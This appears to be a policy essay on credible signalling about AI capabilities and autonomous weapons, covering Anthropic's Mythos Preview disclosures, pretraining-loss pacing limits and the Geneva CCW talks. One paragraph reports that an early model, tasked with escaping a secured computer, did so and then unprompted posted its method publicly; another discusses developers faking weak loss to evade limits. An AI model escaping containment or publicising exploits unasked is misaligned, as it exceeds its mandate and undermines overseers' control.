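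*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that AI companies justify releasing models partly by arguing that the models cannot do certain dangerous things. Once a model passes every available test of those abilities, the company needs other evidence. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It relied most on its staff's experience of working with the model. It also interviewed researchers to confirm that people, with little help from AI, had made the advances behind the model's unusually large improvement. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate in public, because the advances were commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but other readers have to trust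 Anthropic or the reviewers.

### Kaplan's disclosure about Claude

Agreements to slow AI development would give every developer a reason to understate what its models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss figures and explained why he would not rely on them for a limit.

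One of Kaplan's reasons was that a developer can fake a bad loss at almost no cost. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of his post, gives the example of changing how quickly training slows down near its end, which can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for a low loss. To look weak on broad tests of ability, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could more easily catch that lie. Spence's condition also applies here, so a measure is useful for a limit if developers that want to evade the limit find the measure expensive to fake.

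Loss can also rank models wrongly, because it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches them to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149).

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every competitor at release. Outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates such figures from prices and hardware, said he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series and now thought Anthropic had used about half as much hardware as he had assumed. He added that the largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.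 Anthropic had corrected a similar guess in March 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that it would not count as a 10²⁶ model (quoted in Willison 2025). Rivals that judge ability by training compute, or hope to enforce an agreement by monitoring it, may therefore miss a strong model.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figure for its training compute, and the company had reasons to understate it. A low number makes its researchers look efficient, and 10²⁶ is also the threshold at which American state laws impose safety duties on developers. However, Anthropic has asked legislators since June to lower that threshold to 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A company that understated its compute to avoid regulation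 would be unlikely to make that request, though Anthropic may still have understated the figure to look efficient.

### Conceal or reveal?

Armed forces have long had to choose between using a secret capability to impress a rival and saving it for war. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), describe this trade-off in long peacetime competitions. A weapon cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but a rival that learns about it may find a countermeasure. Earlier scholars mostly thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal one if it could be duplicated, or if the rival may be unable to counter it.

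Suppose a secret weapon is worth 10 to a state in a war, and revealing it brings a political gain of 3.

| Situation | Expected military loss from revealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has a 20% chance of countering it | 20% × 10 = 2 | Reveal |
| The rival has a 60% chance of countering it | 60% × 10 = 6 | Conceal |
| The same 60% chance, but the state has a substitute worth 6 | 60% × 4 = 2.4 | Reveal |

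A state can also reveal that a weapon exists while hiding how it works. In 1980 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, announced that American engineers could build aircraft that were hard to detect by radar, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge its stealth fighter until 1988. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a partial disclosure may lead a rival to waste money defending against a weapon it only partly understands.

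Green and Long's reasoning fits a single software flaw well. If a state proves its ability to attack by showing a rival the flaw, the rival can usually repair it. A state that plans to use the flaw in an attack should therefore conceal it.

The ability to keep finding flaws, by contrast, survives the loss of any one of them. Anthropic tested this with a version of the Firefox browser that had some of its defences removed. In almost every successful attack, Mythos Preview exploited the same two bugs. When Anthropic took those two away, the model still did better than earlier Claude models by using others. A state with such a model has substitutes for each flaw it reveals, which by Green and Long's argument makes it more willing to reveal what the model can do. It can show this without giving up any real flaw by letting an outside tester run the model against a simulated network.

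Three features of software still favour secrecy, or at least weaken the comparison with weapons. First, defenders who learn that such a model exists can hurry to repair all their systems, even without knowing which flaws it has found. Second, rivals may try to build one themselves. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange with Green and Long about the spread of technology, discusses a similar danger. Third, AI advantages are short. If competitors will have a similar model in six months, concealment protects six months of advantage, whereas a submarine technology might stay ahead for decades. A government with a short lead may prefer to use it quietly at once, or to announce it while the announcement is still impressive.

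### A warning, a safety signal or an advertisement?

Anthropic faced a commercial version of this choice with Mythos Preview. It began using the model internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and announced Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other partners access to the model. Anthropic (2026) said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

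The announcement warned defenders that attackers might soon have similar tools. Much of the evidence was impossible to check at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, so publishing them would have helped attackers. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, complained that the system card gave no count of the flaws and used the word "thousands" only about transcripts. A developer in this position can publish a digital fingerprint of each bug report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the flaw is repaired and the report is public, anyone can confirm that the developer had already written the report when it published the fingerprint.

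Outside tests made the central claim more believable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and discover flaws without help, work that would take professionals days. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reproduces its findings. But the institute had directed the model to attack and given it network access, and the outside tests in the system card used weakly defended networks. The tests are better evidence that the model was dangerous to poorly protected organisations than that it could defeat well-defended ones.

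Anthropic's announcement that it was withholding a model works as a safety signal if a less careful company would have released the model. Anthropic gave up some revenue by withholding it, and according to a footnote in the system card, its safety policy did not require this. A voluntary decision is better evidence of caution than compliance with a requirement, because careless companies would comply too. But a careless company might also hold back a model if it feared lawsuits, lacked the hardware to serve millions of users or expected the publicity to be worth more than the sales. Observers who don't know what Anthropic expected to lose should raise their estimate of the company's caution only modestly.

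There is a precedent for reading Anthropic's system card as advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because of safety concerns, and kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) opens by comparing the two cases. Some of the system card's most alarming passages would also impress a customer. Anthropic reported that a tester had told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. By reporting this, Anthropic admitted poor control of the model but also showed its skill. Other passages make poor advertising. Anthropic wrote that early reports of the model making major research contributions on its own had proved less significant when staff looked into them, and that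 it had found oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model.

The three readings can all be true, since a company can sincerely fear a product and enjoy the attention it brings. But they need different evidence. The institute's tests support the claim about the model's ability whatever Anthropic's motives were, but no test of the model can show why Anthropic withheld it.

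Later events did little to show whether Anthropic was being cautious or building demand. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the ban at the end of the month, and by 1 July the public could use Fable 5, which Anthropic said had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. In August the company widened access to Mythos 5 and said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the limited release had given defenders time to repair flaws. A cautious company would wait for safeguards before a general release, but a company building demand might follow the same timetable. The June suspension was expensive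 for Anthropic, but it is evidence of its sincerity in April only if Anthropic expected its warning to provoke the government.

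## What have states said, paid and conceded in the talks on autonomous weapons?

Outside testers can check what an AI model can do, but observers can only judge whether a government would accept limits on its weapons by how it behaves when limits are proposed. In November 2026 the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument", the diplomats' word for any agreed text, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

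### A convention that any member can block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980, sets general rules and leaves each type of weapon to a separate protocol. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used one. The latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

The convention has 128 member states. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government can help write one and then decide not to join. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the laser protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

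Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop them from adopting a text, opening negotiations or settling an agenda. Any agreement can therefore go only as far as the least willing member accepts. The rule keeps the main military powers in the talks. Singapore's delegate defended this aim at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out.

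The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts text for the members to consider. Every member can take part, and the group also works by consensus, so an unwilling state has two chances to block a rule, first in the group and then at the members' meeting.

### From "questions" to "elements"

In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts to discuss the questions autonomous weapons raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference established the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the CCW's *Final report* (2017).

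In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles. One was that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies may fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Another was that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The major military powers could all accept these principles. Endorsing them was cheap talk because they did not require any state to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or publish a record.

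In November 2023, members gave the GGE its next important mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in CCW 2025). The last four words allowed both supporters and opponents of a treaty to approve it. It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government briefing, and members hoped to complete the work by the end of 2025. *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, argued that after ten years of discussion, only a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument would be a meaningful advance.

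The group took the full three years and met for a total of 30 days. In 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text", which the delegations revised over the next two years. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore accept a paragraph for months and withdraw its agreement in the final week, so accepting it early committed the state to almost nothing.

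Some states wanted to move faster and issued a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By November 2025, 46 states had joined it. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate by the GGE's session in March 2026. The members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and set the dates for the following year.

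### What the September report lost

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A system does not count if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The report calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. It also rules out shifting responsibility to a machine.

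Several governments regretted what had been removed from the text. Brazil's delegate told the United Nations meeting that every earlier version had required autonomous weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable, and that the final one did not. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), The Washington Post identified them as the United States and Russia, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen.

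These deletions are more informative than most of the speeches. The elements were not binding, so a government that thought them harmless had little reason to annoy dozens of others by deleting them in the last week. The United States and Russia probably expected the wording to matter later, as the starting point for a treaty or a standard that critics could quote. Lawyers' usual dislike of vague terms may explain some of the cuts. In public, the American delegate called the report a success "of which we all should be proud".

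### What each side asked for in November

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what the GGE should do next. Governments brought three main proposals, and the final decision matched none of them.

| Proposal | Text to produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
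| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| What the conference adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, circulated a two-year plan for the talks on 23 October. It gave negotiators a year longer than the seven-country plan (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Schialer wanted a text that most members could support and that would not drive away the military powers.

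In its working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. A government that only wanted delay would make the same arguments as one that sincerely preferred flexible guidelines.

Under the American plan, the GGE would have met for ten days a year, or 30 days in total, before producing its first version at the end of 2029. Peru's plan also provided 30 days of meetings but finished in 2028, so the American plan added time only between meetings. Experts could use that time for technical work, which the American delegate had said in September would need more detail than before. Armed forces could also use it to field more weapons before any text existed.

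At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that each state should decide how to exercise human control, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. The delegate also promised that Russia would work constructively. The objections predicted Russia's behaviour in November much better than the promise did. A government gains little goodwill by opposing a popular cause, so observers have more reason to believe its opposition than a general offer to cooperate.

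Britain, France and Germany all supported further talks without insisting on how they should end. Britain wanted a mandate with broad support, and Germany looked forward to deeper work on "a meaningful instrument". France went furthest, saying that the new mandate could be a mandate to negotiate, but then offered to work towards any mandate that could win consensus. That offer leaves the decision to whichever state objects most. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian later listed the three, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

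China's delegate told the September meeting that it "supports continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention". The delegate expected the Review Conference to agree on a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but mentioned neither a binding protocol nor a deadline. The statement committed China to nothing that Russia or the United States had refused. China then abstained in an October vote on the subject in a General Assembly committee. The Guardian reported that China expressed support or willingness for a new protocol during the November conference. That would go further than the September statement, but Russia was already obstructing the conference by then.

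### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia's first objections were procedural. The day before the conference opened on 16 November, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak. The dispute disrupted the opening day, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and its members could not formally review how the convention was working.

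Negotiators still exchanged drafts. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the central sentence changed over the last two nights.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | To negotiate a protocol, with weaker alternatives in square brackets |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
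| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then without one |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | To "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account of the participants' motives needs some caution. The order of the drafts is easier to trust because it ends with the wording that the conference adopted. The Guardian's sources accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith but said the delegates from the United States, the other main opponent, had been looking for a compromise.

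Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling explained why such a claim can help a negotiator: if one side has no authority to concede, the other must concede. Nobody in Geneva could check the instructions, so the claim was cheap talk. Russia made it more believable by holding out until shortly before 5:00 on Saturday morning, which risked the collapse of talks in a forum it had called the best possible platform for the subject.

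The majority had to decide whether Russia was bluffing. Suppose a mandate to negotiate was worth 10 to a pro-treaty state, a weaker mandate was worth 3, and no mandate was worth 0. Holding out would have made sense only if the chance that Russia would give way was above 30%. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had said delegates could not leave "with empty hands". An opponent who hears such a remark learns that the speaker would accept a poor deal, and so has more reason to hold out.

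In the final document, the members gave the GGE until 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", a phrase also used in 2023. The group will set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, consider measures to help states follow it, and ask whether the law needs further development. It will also recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It meets next from 1 to 5 March 2027.

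### Why 163 votes reveal so little

On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. They could not block the resolution because the General Assembly decides by majority, but the resolution cannot bind the CCW.

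States with very different aims could also vote yes, because the resolution called for "an instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The CCW has 128 members, so at least 35 of the 163 votes came from countries that have no say in its decisions and could not commit themselves to negotiate there by voting yes. Some of those countries still care a great deal about the subject. On the last day in Geneva, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair in protest at the exclusion of non-members.

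The consensus rule gives insincere members a further advantage. Suppose a government privately wants no limits on its weapons. It would lose 10 units of value from a binding protocol and gain 1 from a reputation for supporting it. The government benefits from supporting the protocol in public as long as there is less than a 10% chance that its support will help bring the protocol about.

| Other members' positions | Chance that its support leads to a protocol | Expected cost | What the government does |
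|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and the United States both refuse | 2% | 0.2 | Supports a protocol |
| Only Russia refuses | 8% | 0.8 | Supports a protocol |
| Nobody else refuses | 50% | 5 | Objects, or asks for more time |

These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate a real incentive. As long as Russia is certain to object, a government that strongly opposes a treaty can call for one alongside governments that want it. Signalling theory calls this pooling, because both types of government send the same signal. Public support for a treaty increases the reward for calling for one. A survey by Dynata for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94% of British respondents supported an international agreement to control AI weapons.

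Midway through the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reported. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the coalition's worldwide count as 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents. These figures are good evidence that support is popular. They can't show how many supporters would sign a treaty that limited their own forces, and being open to negotiations commits a state to little.

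A concession by a major military power would be much stronger evidence that it would accept binding limits than a vote in the First Committee. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States would accept such limits. If a willing government would vote yes 95% of the time and an unwilling one 80% of the time, an American yes vote would raise the estimate to only about 12%. If a willing government would agree to negotiate a binding protocol half the time and an unwilling one 5% of the time, an American agreement to negotiate would raise the estimate from 10% to 53%.

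If Russia and the United States both stopped objecting, any other government that disliked the treaty would have to object itself or accept the limits. Observers might then learn more about the positions of Britain, China, Japan and Turkey than they have from years of statements.

The five votes against the resolution are more informative than the votes for it, because opposition was unpopular and brought no practical benefit in a committee that could not start negotiations. The American vote against it was also a change, since the United States did not oppose resolution 79/62, which the Assembly passed on the same subject in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. However, that resolution called for consultations in New York, a smaller request than negotiations.

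### What each move would cost an insincere state

In the talks, states mostly expressed support for limits, opposition to them, or a willingness to compromise. For each move, an observer can ask what a state would lose by making it insincerely.

| Move | What an insincere state would pay |
|---|---|
| Voting for a General Assembly resolution | Almost nothing while another state blocks negotiations |
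| Joining the statement of readiness to negotiate | A little, because critics can quote its commitment to a particular text |
| Submitting a working paper with dates | Some freedom to change its position later |
| Blocking the agenda | Goodwill, time and the credibility of the forum |
| Accepting a deadline | Very little while it can veto the report |

The states that signed the joint statement endorsed a text that others could read, so their promise was more specific than a vote for "an instrument". But they offered only to start negotiating, and could still have rejected the result. The number of signatories rose quickly while the United States and Russia kept their positions, which suggests that states gave up little by joining.

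The seven countries' working paper asked for 25 days of meetings and a draft protocol within a year. A government that merely wanted to look supportive could have backed Peru's slower plan, so the shorter deadline is some evidence that the seven are serious. None of them is among the largest military powers, though, so the limits would probably restrict them less. Opponents also take a risk when they submit a working paper. The United States argued against binding rules in its paper, and other governments can quote that paper if the United States later claims to support a treaty.

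Russia's objections over observers are strong evidence that it wanted to prevent or weaken a mandate. A state that was willing to negotiate but cared about the EU's speaking rights could have recorded its objection and let the talks continue. Russia kept objecting, and on the final Friday it repeatedly took the floor with minor amendments. It had little reason to accept the resulting anger unless the delay was useful to it. We can't infer from this how far Russia plans to automate its own weapons, since a state might oppose a treaty simply to keep its options open.

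The United States had asked for a first version by the end of 2029 and a final report in 2031, but accepted a report in 2028. Russia had wanted a forum for discussion, but accepted a group that must draft an instrument. These are real changes of position, but both countries kept their vetoes, and the meetings cost little. The conference estimated that ten days of GGE meetings would cost $348,700. If the members split the cost of two years of meetings equally, each would pay about $5,400.

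A missed deadline would have political consequences, because campaigners could cite the date and name the states that blocked the report. The CCW's record suggests that governments can tolerate such criticism. The GGE missed its preferred date of 2025 without visible punishment. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations.

The pro-treaty states gave up much more, including the word "protocol", the word "negotiate" and any reference to prohibitions. In September Panama had said it doubted the value of a group that would only repeat old discussions, and proposed cutting its meetings to five days a year if the new mandate resembled the last one, but the conference kept ten days. Opponents may reasonably conclude that these states prefer weak talks to none, and may hold out again in 2028.

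### What armed forces were doing meanwhile

Armed forces were using AI in combat while diplomats debated the wording. The Straits Times reported that AI-assisted weapons had appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists say drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's delegate told the conference that the weapons under discussion were "already in use".

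A weapon is not autonomous by the GGE's description if a person still chooses each target and the time of attack, so much AI-enabled targeting would fall outside it. The Guardian reported that Israel and the United States had used AI-enabled targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the US military reportedly aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Bot Mutiny, which relayed the figures, had not verified them. At 1,000 decisions an hour, 100 officers working without a break would have six minutes for each one. A state could therefore comply fully with a future agreement on autonomous weapons while people had less and less time to examine what the software proposed.

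American military plans are consistent with American diplomacy. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. An internal memo dated 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference, set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, DefenseScoop reported that December. A new command needs staff, money and senior officers, so it is better evidence than a speech that the United States intends to rely on autonomous systems.

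The command breaks no American promise, since the United States had openly opposed binding limits. It is also weak evidence about human control, because its commanders could require a person to approve every strike or allow machines to act alone. But it should be operating about a year before the GGE delivers its report. By then the armed forces will have organised people and budgets around these weapons, which would make binding limits harder for the United States to accept. If it accepted them despite this, rivals would have more reason to believe that it meant to keep them.

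It is harder to compare words with conduct for states that support a treaty. The Guardian reported that Ukraine, whose army depends heavily on drones, was among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. Ukraine may sincerely want rules that also restrain Russia. It could equally have expected Russia to block the protocol, in which case its support put none of its own weapons at risk. Its continued use of drones is consistent with both explanations.

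### Was the outcome a success?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a "significant step forward". They argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively.

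The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, regretted that members had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk.

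The Swiss have a point about the text. In 2023 the members asked only for elements of an instrument, and now they want the full instrument, in two years instead of three. The GGE must also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, which will make the question harder to avoid in 2028. The critics are right that no opponent of binding rules has accepted them, and that any member can still block the recommendation.

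The ICRC also said that the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal. That majority showed clearly what most governments want to be seen supporting, but few of them had to risk anything to join it.

States that want a treaty could take the more demanding step of negotiating one outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks in the CCW failed to produce a ban. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that such agreements can take as little as 15 months. Løvold argues that serious governments now have to go outside the CCW.

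A treaty without Russia or the United States would limit only its members' weapons, so some sincere supporters would stay out for fear of their neighbours. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them out of the CCW. So a low number of signatures would not prove that the other supporters were insincere. But signing would mean giving up weapons that rivals might keep, which an insincere government would find much harder than voting in New York.

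## Why are promises about autonomous weapons hard to make credible?

A state's promise to give up autonomous weapons covers only the weapons it defines as autonomous. States have no agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The Pentagon's definition has barely changed since 2012 and is close to that of the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Both cover weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator intervening. China's definition is so narrow that few weapons would ever meet it.

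### China's offer to ban a weapon that few armies want

On 13 April 2018, China's delegation told the GGE that it wanted to negotiate a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Only 26 countries supported a ban at the time, and the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had rejected one. Kania (2018) explained in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the offer would restrain China very little because, as the delegation stressed, the ban would apply only to use, so states could still develop and stockpile the weapons.

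A few days earlier, China had also released a position paper that limited the term to weapons that are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five characteristics and used them to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which states could prohibit. It called weapons "acceptable" if they always stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. The table applies this paper's categories and the American definition to four imaginary drones.

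| Drone | American definition | China's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Searches an area and attacks anything that looks like a tank, but its operator can call it back | Autonomous | Acceptable, if the operator's supervision counts as human control |
| The same drone with no way to call it back | Autonomous | In neither category |
| Attacks anyone it finds, with no way to call it back | Autonomous | In neither category, because it does not learn |
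| The same drone with software that teaches itself unexpected new abilities | Autonomous | Unacceptable |

Only the last drone has all five characteristics. Humanitarian law already forbids a weapon that kills soldiers and civilians alike, and commanders have their own reasons to avoid one they cannot stop, since it might attack their own troops. A government would lose almost nothing by giving up such a weapon, whatever it planned to do with its other drones, so the offer is cheap talk that doesn't reveal those plans.

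Kania thought China's forces were unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons anyway, because Chinese commanders value centralised control and hesitate to give even their own subordinates much freedom. So China may well be sincere about the weapons it has defined. However, a 2011 entry in the Chinese military's dictionary of terms defines an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. That definition would cover the first two drones in the table.

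On the day China offered in Geneva to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest did not contradict the offer, because a ban on use still allows a state to build and test the weapons. If war came, rivals would have to trust that state to leave finished weapons in storage when they were most useful. A ban on development would give rivals more warning, because a state that broke it would first have to design and build the weapon in secret. The GGE's draft has a smaller gap of this kind. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants objected to a paragraph that would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures.

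China has changed its position on a treaty more often than it has changed its definition of autonomous weapons. It supported a binding protocol in its paper for the December 2016 session. Its April 2018 paper did not include that support, although its delegation then called for a protocol in spoken remarks. In its 2022 paper, China again suggested a legal instrument, but only for weapons with all five characteristics, and left each country to choose its own measures for other weapons. In October 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", once states had agreed on working characterisations and the scope of the rules.

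That condition makes the promise even safer to give. Agreement requires consensus, so China can keep the conditions from maturing by withholding its consent. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) found the five-part test unchanged through the GGE's 2025 sessions and described China's stance as comfortable and low-risk. China would give stronger evidence of restraint if it dropped the test's requirement that a weapon learn and evolve. Its ban would then cover the third drone in the table, and an armed force that wanted such a drone would have to give it up.

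### Promises made outside the Geneva talks

The United States has relied more on national policy and voluntary declarations. Its main policy is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the one from 2012. It aims to make failures less likely and less serious, and it sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

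*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how the directive turns human control into engineering requirements. Designers must give commanders and operators the means to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time its operators intended, it must stop or request further human input. Before the armed forces field a weapon, lawyers review it and engineers test its hardware and software under realistic conditions. The 2023 version of the directive also created a working group to support reviews by senior officials.

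Any military wants weapons that work, so foreign governments have good reason to believe that the United States will test its own. They have less reason to believe that it would give up a weapon that passed. The "appropriate" level of human judgment that US policy requires could also mean approving each shot or only approving the mission, so a critic would struggle to prove a breach.

If a Pentagon official skipped a review of a lethal autonomous weapon, outsiders would probably not find out. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would say little about how it was carrying out these reviews, even after repeated questions. The official might face discipline, but the United States would owe other countries nothing.

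The government can also change the policy instead of breaking it. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision within 90 days, partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary what would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or weakened human judgment. On 24 July, Just Security still described the revision as pending.

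A law would constrain the government more than a directive, provided that legislators can see what the Pentagon is doing. If Congress writes limits into law, a later administration has to persuade Congress to repeal them or risk a fight over its budget. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

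In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary statement that more than 50 states have endorsed. Endorsers say they will conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that sentence before it opened a revised text for endorsement in November 2023. That commitment was among the clearest in the document, and a government accused of breaking it would have had little room to argue about words such as "appropriate".

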